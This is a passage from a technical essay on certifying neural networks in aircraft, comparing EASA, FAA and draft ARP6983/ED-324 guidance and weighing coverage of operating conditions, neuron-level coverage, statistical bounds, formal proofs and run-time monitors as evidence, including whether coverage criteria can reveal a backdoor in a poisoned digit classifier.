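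The Concept Paper is not binding. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, to serve until formal rules exist. But EASA already bases its case-by-case conditions for early applicants on these objectives, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, wrote that paper for the 2025 European Rotorcraft Forum.

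### What EASA wants developers to cover

Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, the developer has to show that the learning process is free of significant errors, that the network meets its requirements and that it will perform well on inputs that were not in its training data. The work starts with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the machine-learning component is meant to work. For a runway sign reader, the ODD could specify the weather, the time of day and the distance to the sign. EASA also expects the ODD to include parameters that matter only to the sensor, such as image blur from a vibrating camera.

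The word "coverage" appears at several stages after that:

| What the developer checks | What the tests or data must cover | EASA objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test data | The whole ODD | DM-08 |
| Behaviour of the trained network | Every requirement | LM-10, LM-16 |
| Performance of the trained network | All pairs of ODD parameters | LM-16 |
| Stability of the trained network under small disturbances | The whole ODD | LM-12, LM-16 |
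| Software that runs the network | Whatever existing software guidance requires | IMP-05 |
| The finished component | Every requirement, and all pairs of ODD parameters | IMP-11, IMP-12 |

EASA's Objective LM-16 for trained networks closely resembles the last round of checks in DO-178C. Both start by confirming that the test procedures are correct, that any unexpected results have been explained and that the tests cover the requirements. In place of DO-178C's structural coverage, LM-16 then covers the operating conditions, with checks on performance across pairs of operational design domain (ODD) parameters and stability across the whole ODD.

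### All pairs of parameters

EASA does not explain "all pairs" further. The usual meaning in software testing is that every value of one parameter must occur together with every value of each other parameter in at least one test. Suppose a sign reader has an ODD with three parameters, each with two values. Four images are then enough:

| Image | Weather | Light | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | clear | day | clean |
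| 2 | clear | night | dirty |
| 3 | snow | day | dirty |
| 4 | snow | night | clean |

These images contain all 12 pairs, including snow at night, a dirty sign at night and a dirty sign in snow. But no image shows a dirty sign in snow at night, so a network that fails only when all three conditions occur together would pass.

Accepting this weakness keeps the number of tests manageable. Ten parameters with five values each have about 9.8 million full combinations but only 1,125 pairs. Each image covers 45 pairs, so 25 images could in theory cover them all, although a real test set would need somewhat more. MC/DC involves a similar trade-off, since it replaces all combinations of conditions with a much smaller set.

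One image per pair would give little evidence of performance, however. If a network reads 299 independent images without an error, a developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Collecting about 300 images for each of the 1,125 pairs would take at least 7,500 images, because each image counts towards 45 pairs. Collecting about 300 for every full combination would take 2.9 billion. EASA does not state how many images each pair needs, or how finely a developer should divide a continuous parameter such as distance. Developers are as free to choose these divisions as they are to choose the threshold in neuron coverage, and one who divides distance into "near" and "far" will reach full coverage sooner than one who uses ten steps.

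Gaps in this kind of coverage are much easier to interpret than inactive neurons. EASA recognizes that the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another, so some pairs of values will never occur. An engineer can dismiss falling snow at an air temperature of 30 °C without analysis. If the missing pair is snow and night, the engineer knows to take photographs of snow at night.

The method cannot find a condition that nobody listed. If the ODD has no parameter for low sun behind the sign, a test set can cover every pair and still contain no such image. EASA asks specialists in both the aircraft system and machine learning to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. Requirements for ordinary software are reviewed in a similar way, but DO-178C also uses structural coverage to reveal some of the requirements that reviewers missed, and there is no equivalent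 second check for a table of ODD parameters.

### Complete and representative data

EASA distinguishes a data set's completeness from its representativeness. A complete set contains examples from everywhere in the ODD, while a representative one contains them in the proportions the network will meet in service. If snow falls on 2% of flights, a test set in which half the images show snow may be complete, but the network's average score on it will not predict how well the network performs in service.

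One way to check completeness is to divide the space of inputs into boxes, with one dimension for each operating parameter, and count the data points in each box. Manifold combination coverage works on the same principle, but there an autoencoder chooses the dimensions, whereas here a developer names them. EASA also describes methods from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning:

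- Principal component analysis compresses each data point to two or three numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible. A person then looks at the plot for empty areas and dense clusters.
- Graph-based analysis follows combinations of features through the data and shows which of them are rare. It suits data with few dimensions.
- Entropy-based analysis looks for regions of the data that are so complex that they probably need more examples.
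- Sample-wise similarity analysis compares one data set with another, for instance the test set with the training set.

For simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, EASA suggests using standard statistical tests to check whether the data follow the expected distribution. It warns that these tests may not be thorough enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

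Based on MLEAP's findings, EASA says that developers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, usually, much expert judgement. It asks for coverage of the ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" but sets no figure. Under DO-178C, by contrast, the target is 100% coverage of statements, decisions or conditions, and engineers must account for any gaps.

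*Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) also notes that EASA's guidance calls for complete ODD coverage, but that there is no standard engineering method for demonstrating it. The paper proposes a method and applies it to VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system. VerticalCAS takes a few numbers as input, such as relative altitude, so its domain is far easier to divide up than a domain of runway camera images.

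### A bound on errors in service

EASA also asks for something that no coverage criterion provides, a limit on how much worse the network might perform in service than in development. This is a generalisation bound. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

The gap is the difference between the error rate on the training data and the expected error rate in service. N is the number of training examples, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit.

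For large networks the result is nearly useless. With d = 100,000, a million training examples and δ = 5%, the formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges the problem and points to bounds that use a separate test set and do not depend on the model's complexity. One standard version, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

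gap < √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of test examples and the gap is now the amount by which the error rate in service could exceed the rate on the test set. For 10,000 test images and δ = 5%, this is 1.2 percentage points, whatever the size of the network.

A bound like this is much closer to what a safety engineer needs than the share of neurons that have been active. But it holds only if the test images are an independent random sample of the conditions in service, so it depends on how well the ODD is defined and the data are collected. Ten thousand frames from a few landings are not independent, and photographs taken only in summer do not represent winter.

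### The software around the network

Code coverage still applies to the software that runs the trained network. EASA's objective IMP-05 requires an appropriate development process for this software, and EASA expects its existing guidance, AMC 20-115D, through which it accepts DO-178C, to provide one. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) also say that developers should follow AMC 20-115D for this software.

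A level C network would therefore still need statement coverage of its inference code. One input usually provides it, as in the toy network example. EASA says the existing guidance may need additions for problems specific to networks, such as memory management, but does not propose a different kind of coverage.

Even this easy objective could be difficult to meet on some hardware. Networks that process camera images need a lot of computing power, and graphics processors are the convenient way to get it. Cima and colleagues point out that the drivers and some of the software layers for these processors are proprietary and often closed to outside inspection. An applicant who lacks a library's source code cannot measure which of its statements have run. They see fewer obstacles with custom chips, where the developer controls more of the design but also has more to verify.

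### Looking for behaviour nobody asked for

Under DO-178C, unexecuted code can lead an engineer to a function that no requirement specifies. EASA also wants confidence that a neural network has no unintended behaviour. For this it relies partly on the closing checks in LM-16 and partly on explainability, the ability to show people how a network produces its results.

Some of the explainability methods that EASA mentions examine individual parts of a network. One searches for the inputs that activate a part most strongly, much as DeepXplore adjusted an image to activate a chosen neuron. Another displays the activations for a particular input. Both produce an image for an engineer to interpret rather than a percentage. The image could help someone notice that a neuron in a sign reader responds to the white square of a poisoned image, but these methods don't establish how many neurons the engineer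 should look at. EASA describes the methods as illustrative and expects them to change as research advances.

EASA also expects robustness tests that do not come from the requirements. These include adversarial cases, which EASA suggests formal methods could help to find. A formal method proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in some region. The earlier calculation of the distance from an input of the toy network to the decision boundary is a small example, because it shows that the network gives the same answer for every input within that distance.

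*IPC Project ForMuLA*, by EASA and Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for several objectives in EASA's Concept Paper. EASA cautions in the Concept Paper that these methods currently seem limited to local evaluations. For example, a proof about inputs close to one runway image doesn't establish how the network behaves on a different image.

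A developer could still offer neuron coverage to EASA as supporting evidence, since applicants propose their own means of meeting the objectives. It would fit best under data completeness, because EASA already expects several methods there and experiments have found coverage most informative for that purpose. EASA has not said how much weight it would give such evidence.

### The FAA starts from individual projects

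While EASA began by writing objectives, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to learn from applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on a means of compliance for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. In this function, a small neural network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Collins documented the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and the results of testing it against its requirements. The FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the document it usually uses for questions that existing guidance does not cover.

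Collins chose this function because it was suitable for level D. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so an error should have only minor consequences. Level D requires no structural coverage, so the agreement sets no precedent for how the FAA would treat such coverage at higher levels.

The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained model it wants evidence about. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

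| Property | What the developer has to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD and outside it |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions |
| Level of confidence | How good each calculated output is, in statistical terms |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
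| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the valid range of inputs |

Only data completeness is a form of coverage, and it concerns inputs. The FAA wants applicants to provide direct evidence of sensitivity, which comes closest to the robustness that researchers have tried to infer from neuron coverage. The experiments with 100 networks support asking for direct evidence, since coverage was at best weakly related to robustness scores.

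Bezzecchi and colleagues are more openly critical of structural coverage than either authority. They say it loses its discriminating power because every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%. Cofer (2023) had already said in a presentation that structural coverage metrics "don't work" for networks, because full coverage is too easy to achieve and cannot reveal unintended behaviour or missing requirements.

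This argument is correct for code coverage and for any measure that counts a neuron once the computer has calculated its output. It does not apply to neuron coverage with a high threshold, since ten inputs fell far short of full coverage in tests by Pei and colleagues. Sign-sign coverage is even harder to satisfy. The objection about unintended behaviour has better support, since coverage under most criteria did not rise when researchers added poisoned digits to a test suite. These are the views of engineers in industry, so they are not a rejection by the FAA or EASA.

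### A joint standard, still in draft

DO-178C can be used in both the US and Europe because the FAA and EASA accept the same text. SAE International and EUROCAE are trying to achieve this for machine learning with a document numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee, formed in 2019, described the seventh draft in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting that August.

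That draft applies to networks that are trained on labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. It covers airborne systems only up to level C. For air traffic systems on the ground, which have their own scales of software levels, its limit is one step higher than EASA accepted in its Concept Paper. The committee planned to cover other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a later issue.

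The schedule has slipped. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then opened the draft to public comment until mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with use cases and other supporting documents to follow in mid-2027.

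Until the standard is published, nobody can cite its final position on coverage. The August 2025 presentation does not mention structural or neuron coverage, but it is a short overview, so the omission is weak evidence about a long technical document. Bezzecchi and colleagues give better evidence of how the standard will treat code. They say that it adds a machine learning layer between the system and its software, and that DO-178C continues to apply to the software unchanged. If so, statement coverage of the inference code would remain an objective at level C, as it is in EASA's guidance.

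The standard also needs the authorities' approval to have much effect. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried about whether the standard would be ready in time for rulemaking under the EU's AI Act. The FAA objected, more fundamentally, that the draft put too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. This matters for coverage because a coverage figure is mainly evidence that someone tested thoroughly, while the FAA's six properties are about what the model does.

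### Level C and the two sign readers

For example, structural coverage became an issue for Dmitriev and colleagues' runway sign reader only in the level C version. They justified the missing statement coverage by citing two dissimilar networks and a monitor.

Aviation practice also lets a developer, in some cases, assign each of two independent components a lower level than the function they support, if a serious failure can happen only when both go wrong. Two level D networks could then support a level C function, and neither would need structural coverage. But Dmitriev and colleagues treated the missing statement coverage as something they had to justify, which would have been unnecessary if only level D objectives had applied to the networks' code.

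EASA has restricted this option. Its Concept Paper allows no reduction in assurance level for items within a machine-learning component, at least until there is more experience with the technology. Two dissimilar networks inside one level C component would therefore both have to meet the level C objectives, even though the dissimilar design could make the system safer.

The simplest solution for the inference code is to measure statement coverage. That would satisfy the objective as written, but it would not address the other gap Dmitriev and colleagues identified, in tracing weights to requirements.

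### No answer yet for levels A and B

Decision coverage is required from level B and MC/DC only at level A, so the analogy between MC/DC and neurons matters most at the highest level. In its Concept Paper, EASA says it will not initially accept machine-learning components that contain level A or B items, because some of the means of compliance for the most critical systems do not exist yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee drafting the ED-324 standard has not agreed on even initial guidance for these levels.

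What should replace MC/DC in a network is therefore still an open question. An authority not satisfied with MC/DC of the inference code would have to define what further evidence it requires, and each candidate becomes resource-intensive at the scale of a real system.

Sign-sign coverage is the closest analogue. Cima and colleagues estimate that a network for detecting objects in 12-megapixel images can have around 100 million parameters. Nearly every weight in such a network connects at least one pair of neurons, so there are roughly 100 million or more pairs to cover. At the speed Sun and colleagues reported for their small digit networks, solving one linear programme for each pair would take one and a half to three years on a single laptop. More computers or a gradient search would shorten this, but each programme also takes longer to solve for a larger network.

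A rule for networks could also require stricter coverage of the ODD. DO-178C moves from statements to decisions and then to conditions as the software level rises, and the rule could similarly move from pairs of parameters to groups of three. In the example with ten parameters of five values each, this would increase the number of combinations to cover from 1,125 to 15,000. These would include the dirty sign in snow at night, but not any condition that the ODD leaves out.

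Statistical evidence has a different limitation, which is the amount of test data it needs. Showing with 95% confidence that a network makes fewer than one error in a million images takes about three million independent images with no errors. A test campaign might achieve that for one set of conditions, but any retraining would produce a new network to test, and EASA warns that changing a model in response to its test results may also require a new, independent test set.

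## Should certification drop coverage for neural networks?

An authority that writes rules for levels A and B could set a target for a neuron-level measure, accept such a measure as supporting evidence, or leave it out and ask for other evidence, and each option has supporters.

Usman and colleagues expect structural criteria to enter certification procedures because researchers already use them widely and they resemble the accepted measures for ordinary software. They do not recommend this, and they conclude that many of the criteria are insensitive to defects and to how varied a test suite is. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* makes a more direct case for coverage. It presents testing as a way to balance completeness and efficiency when certifying networks, and adds that high coverage can raise users' confidence even if it may not ensure correct behaviour.

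Ashmore and Banks see several uses for neuron-level measures but do not think current ones can take over the role of structural coverage, because they cannot give the confidence that it gives for ordinary software. Ashmore is not hostile to the idea. He co-wrote the journal paper on sign-sign coverage, and two years later he and Banks placed that criterion at the end of a progression from single neurons to effects between layers.

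Others would replace structural coverage. Darren Cofer, who served on the committee that developed DO-178C, would surround the network with monitors that intervene when it behaves incorrectly. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka prefer to measure coverage of the input data. They call their work complementary to sign-sign coverage, but doubt that criteria based on a network's internal structure will bring direct benefits.

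### What a gap in coverage should reveal

Much of the case against neuron-level measures rests on their weak links to errors and robustness. The main criticism of neuron coverage in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, is that a high score is easy to reach without showing that the network is resilient. DO-178C, however, relies on requirements-based tests to find faults and uses coverage analysis to check whether those tests and the requirements themselves are complete, not to measure resilience.

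DO-178C says verification should provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". DO-248C, a companion document that explains DO-178C, lists supporting this confidence as one purpose of structural coverage analysis. Cofer (2020) quotes both passages in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*.

Coverage could serve this purpose even if it did not correlate with the number of faults a test suite finds. Suppose the tests run 999 of a program's 1,000 statements. The 99.9% score is a poor measure of how good the tests are, but the statement they missed might belong to a forgotten maintenance mode that switches off an alarm. Coverage is useful here because it identifies that statement, so an engineer can read it and decide what to do.

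Weak correlations therefore don't settle whether certification should keep a neuron-level measure. A better criterion is whether an uncovered neuron or pair can lead an engineer to a missing test, a missing requirement or unwanted behaviour, as an uncovered line of code can.

### The same dispute about ordinary code

Software engineers have also argued about whether code coverage predicts faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. They used a tool to make thousands of mutants of each program, which are copies with one small deliberate change, and measured what share of the mutants each suite detected.

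When they ignored suite size, this share correlated strongly with coverage (Kendall's τ between 0.79 and 0.95). Among suites of equal size, the correlation was much weaker. For Joda Time, a date library, τ fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, and for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter forms of coverage did no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that developers should use coverage to find under-tested code but not as a target. They also warned that the MC/DC requirement in avionics may raise costs without necessarily improving quality.

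Their evidence for that warning is weak. They measured modified condition coverage, a relative of MC/DC that requires every combination of conditions, and the developers' complete suites reached only 9% to 70% of it. Level A requires full MC/DC, so the study provides little evidence about suites that meet the requirement. They also assumed that any mutant the complete suite missed behaved like the original program, and excluded it. They therefore never counted faults in code that none of the developers' tests ran, although finding such code is the reason for coverage analysis under DO-178C.

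At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) that statement coverage predicted mutant detection well across 250 Java projects. They compared one suite per project with the suites of other projects, because developers usually have to judge a single suite rather than choose among many.

Holmes and Gopinath later joined six other researchers to explain the contradiction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020). They argue that holding size constant necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection, because coverage and size rise together. They add that no developer writes tests by drawing a fixed number at random from a pool. They also found that studying a single fault limits the correlation, because each suite either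 detects the fault or misses it. If 91% of the suites detect it, the correlation can't exceed about 0.56, however good the criterion is.

Only part of this defence carries over to neural networks:

- The limit on correlations for single faults does not explain the weak results for networks, because those studies compared coverage with the share of many inputs that were attacked or misclassified.
- The objection to random suites applies to Chen, Yan and colleagues, who mixed natural and attacked inputs at random. It does not apply to the experiments in which Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage deliberately.
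- Holding size constant is fairer for networks. One Java test may check a single function and another a whole system, whereas two test images are much more alike as units of testing.

Even Inozemtseva and Holmes accept that a test cannot find a fault in code it never runs, so their results don't undermine the use of coverage to find untested code. Neural networks lack this basic link between coverage and faults, as the toy network showed when it gave a right answer and a wrong one using the same five neurons.

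### What an engineer can do about an uncovered neuron

In the best case, an uncovered neuron points to a missing test. Suppose one neuron in a sign-reading network responds only to snow, and the test suite has no images with snow. The neuron stays inactive during testing, so an engineer looks up the training images that activate it most and finds that they all show snow. The engineer then checks that the requirements include snow and adds suitable tests.

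Neuron coverage can reveal a lack of snow in the test images only if the training images contained snow. If they didn't, the network probably has no snow neuron, and coverage can reach 100% without revealing the omission. Code coverage has a similar limit for functions that the programmer forgot to write. If the training images did contain snow, comparing the weather in the training and test images would reveal the gap more directly, provided that someone has recorded the weather.

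An engineer may also find no clear pattern in the images. DeepXplore's method can generate an input that activates the neuron, but adding it to the suite just to raise the score is the shortcut that DO-178C forbids for code. The engineer needs a requirement that explains why the input matters, and can't get one from the neuron.

A missing requirement is even harder to recognise. An engineer who finds an unexplained line of code can read what it does and ask whether the requirements should mention it. But the engineer can't read an inactive neuron's purpose from its weights, and its effect depends on many other neurons. For sign-sign coverage, the engineer would have to explain why a change in one neuron's sign never changed another's, or show that no input could make this happen.

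Another option is to remove a neuron that no test activates. Usman and colleagues say that such a neuron is either unnecessary, so the developer can prune it, or a sign of inadequate testing. Pruning resembles removing dead code, but before removing dead code, an engineer confirms that no requirement depends on it.

The toy network shows the danger of reaching full coverage by removing a neuron instead of adding a test. Suppose s₁, s₂ and s₃ are class scores and the only tests are (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). These tests activate every hidden neuron except r, so neuron coverage at a threshold of zero is 83%. Removing r raises coverage to 100% and changes neither answer. But on the untested input (0, 1), it changes the scores before ReLU from 3, −2 and 8 to 2, 3 and −1, so the network predicts class 2 instead of class 3.

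Ashmore and Banks trace these difficulties to four conditions that make coverage work for ordinary software:

1. There is a complete set of requirements.
2. Developers can break the requirements down until a programmer can code from them.
3. Behaviour is closely linked to the structure of the code.
4. Developers can measure coverage efficiently.

They conclude that none of these applies to neural networks, which is slightly too strong. They acknowledge in their own comparison that developers can break some requirements down. They doubt measurement because highly optimised hardware may not expose individual activations, but a developer could often measure them on another computer before installing the network. Some networks also have complete requirements, such as those that only have to reproduce an existing table of collision avoidance advice.

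The lack of a link between structure and behaviour is a more serious problem. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka point out that a developer cannot force a neuron to have a particular meaning and can only try to work out what it means after training. In a program, the condition b = 0 has a meaning because a programmer chose it to separate two situations. If researchers learn what the parts of a network represent, gaps in coverage could become more informative. Usman and colleagues planned new criteria based on activation patterns that people can interpret, but had not yet tested them.

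### Backdoors as unintended function

A backdoor is unintended function in its plainest form. If a programmer had written the one in the poisoned digit network, the code might contain this line:

```
if the corner contains a white square then answer = 7
```

Ordinary digits have no white square in the corner, so the tests never make the decision true or run the assignment. Coverage analysis reports the gap, and a reviewer finds that the line doesn't implement any requirement. A malicious programmer could hide the same rule in arithmetic without an "if", so code coverage isn't a reliable defence against sabotage, but reviewers would still have readable code to inspect.

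The experiment by Usman and colleagues lets us compare this with a trained network. A tester who does not know about the backdoor would have only clean images, as in their first suite of 1,000 digits. For that suite, the criteria produce very different lists of uncovered items:

| Criterion | Result on clean digits | What remains to investigate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 100% | Nothing |
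| Value-value coverage | 100% | Nothing |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0% | Every pair |
| Neuron boundary coverage | At most one image passed any given limit | Nearly every limit |

To find the backdoor, an engineer needs a short list that includes the neurons responsible, and none of these criteria produces one. Value-value coverage reached 100% by a wide margin, since about 13,000 pairs of images, on average over five runs, covered even the least-covered pair of feature maps. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 left some neurons uncovered, but this coverage fell when triggered digits replaced clean ones, so there is no sign that the trigger used those neurons.

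A backdoor that depended on one neuron with no other function could show up as an uncovered neuron, but ordinary training doesn't force a network to store a backdoor that way. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* describes the problem more generally: unintended behaviour in current airborne software belongs to something identifiable, such as specific lines of code, while in machine learning it may emerge from the training data.

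Boundary coverage became much more informative when the suite contained triggered images. With 100 of them among the 1,000 digits, images passed the most frequently passed limit about 65 times, but the average limit only 0.03 times. A few neurons therefore produced most of the unusual outputs, and an engineer could start with those, but only after someone had supplied the trigger.

The ranges also need to come from clean data. A developer who did not know about the poisoning would include the poisoned training images when setting the ranges, and later triggers might then stay within them. The strong response in the experiment suggests that the ranges used there came from clean images.

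### Uses short of a requirement

Even if neuron-level coverage can't serve as a requirement, it may still be useful for other purposes. Ashmore and Banks suggest five, and the evidence supports some better than others:

- **Deciding whether to collect more training data.** If new images raise coverage very little, they may resemble those the developer already has. But an important new condition could also leave coverage unchanged.
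- **Comparing training data with independent test data.** This has better support, because most of the measures respond to the variety of a suite, and it allows the comparison to reflect how the network responds to the images.
- **Generating extra inputs for training.** Such inputs can help, but retraining without a coverage condition worked about as well.
- **Choosing the better-covered of two similar networks.** The comparison of 100 networks gives little support for this.
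- **Monitoring the network in service.** The triggered digits suggest that unusual activations can reveal some unexpected inputs. Adversarial attacks that barely change the activations would be harder to detect.

None of these uses needs a fixed target. A developer can look for missing images when the score is low without claiming that a high score proves the tests are complete.

The measuring software needs checking too. Usman and colleagues' tool, DNNCov, counts how many tests cover each item to show which parts of a network the tests have exercised least. None of the published single-neuron counts exceeds 255, although the suites contain 800 or 1,000 images. For the clean suite in the adversarial experiment, the highest count at a threshold of zero is 232, which is 1,000 minus three times 256. This suggests that the counter restarts at zero after 255. A neuron active on 260 images would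 then appear active on only four, and an engineer would look for a gap in the wrong place.

### Inference code can keep its coverage

These objections don't apply to the code that runs the network. An engineer can still tell what a missed line there is for, and can trace it to a requirement or remove it. Coverage analysis would find little in the toy network's short loop, but in a general-purpose library it would expose any code for layer types and activation functions that the installed network doesn't use.

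Keeping the coverage requirement for inference code takes little effort compared with measuring neuron pairs. A certification file should record the code coverage results separately from evidence about what the network learned, because readers could otherwise easily mistake 100% statement coverage of the inference code for thorough testing of the network.

### What each replacement covers

For the learned function, no proposed replacement serves every purpose that structural coverage serves in ordinary software.

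| Evidence | Missing tests | Missing requirements | Unintended function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of operating conditions | Reveals them for listed conditions | Does not reveal unlisted conditions | Does not look for it |
| Formal proof | Replaces tests of one property in the region proved | Does not reveal properties nobody stated | Excludes only what would violate the property |
| Comparison with a complete table | Leaves none at the table's grid points | Copies any omissions in the table | Excludes it at the grid points |
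| Run-time monitors | Do not reveal them before use | May expose one by intervening | Limit the harm from behaviour they recognise |
| Backdoor detection | Does not look for them | Does not look for them | Looks for hidden triggers only |
| Scored assurance profile | Reveals some gaps in the data | Depends on reviewers | Catches only what its tests trigger |

Comparing a network with a complete table of correct outputs is the most thorough check, but few problems allow such a table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used this check on simplified collision avoidance systems whose correct advice is already in a large lookup table. They trained a network to reproduce the table, compared the two at every grid point, and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In the best configurations, the network was right for at least 97%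 of the data, and a small table of exceptions corrected the rest. In operation, the system checks the exceptions before using the network.

Neuron coverage would add nothing to this check at the grid points, because the developers have already examined every answer there. The comparison does not cover the points in between, although earlier work on the same idea used formal methods to check continuous regions. The comparison also cannot reveal an error or omission in the original table.

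The method isn't feasible for networks that take camera images, because there are too many possible images and nobody has a table of correct answers for them. TinyTaxiNet takes images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹²⁸ possible images, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Formal proofs need a precise statement of what must hold rather than such a table. Christensen and colleagues note that Reluplex, an early verification tool, proved ten properties of small collision avoidance networks, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with network size. A proof that the system never advises a turn towards a nearby aircraft would not show that the requirements left out the case of a third aircraft.

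*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) addresses level D. It combines checks of the data and of the model's performance, robustness and usability into a score from 0 to 100. The case study is a network that classifies military and civilian vehicles. The data check showed that some images had no record of lighting or weather, a kind of gap that structural coverage would not explain.

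But a single score can hide a serious gap. If the four processes in the scheme had equal weights, three scores of 100 and a verification score of 40 would average 85, which counts as "strong assurance". Under DO-178C, by contrast, a good result elsewhere does not make up for an unexplained gap in structural coverage.

Developers can add run-time monitors in case the network still behaves unexpectedly. Cofer describes a system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a network's estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Separate monitors estimate the same distance from satellite positioning, from conventional image processing and from the aircraft's accelerations. If the aircraft is at risk of leaving the runway, the system slows or stops it. Developers can apply ordinary structural coverage to the monitors' code.

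Monitors and backups serve only part of the purpose of coverage, since they limit the harm from unintended behaviour without finding or removing its cause. The developer also needs a safety rule that a simpler system can check. "Stay on the runway" is such a rule, but checking independently that a network has read a sign correctly may require another network that reads signs. Cofer himself asks whether developers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

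Monitors can still help find missing requirements during testing. In one demonstration, Cofer's team ran a network trained only on morning images at four in the afternoon, and a monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. In a real project, engineers could investigate such an intervention as they would an unexecuted line of code. If they found that afternoon light was the cause, they could add it to the operating conditions, the training data and the tests.
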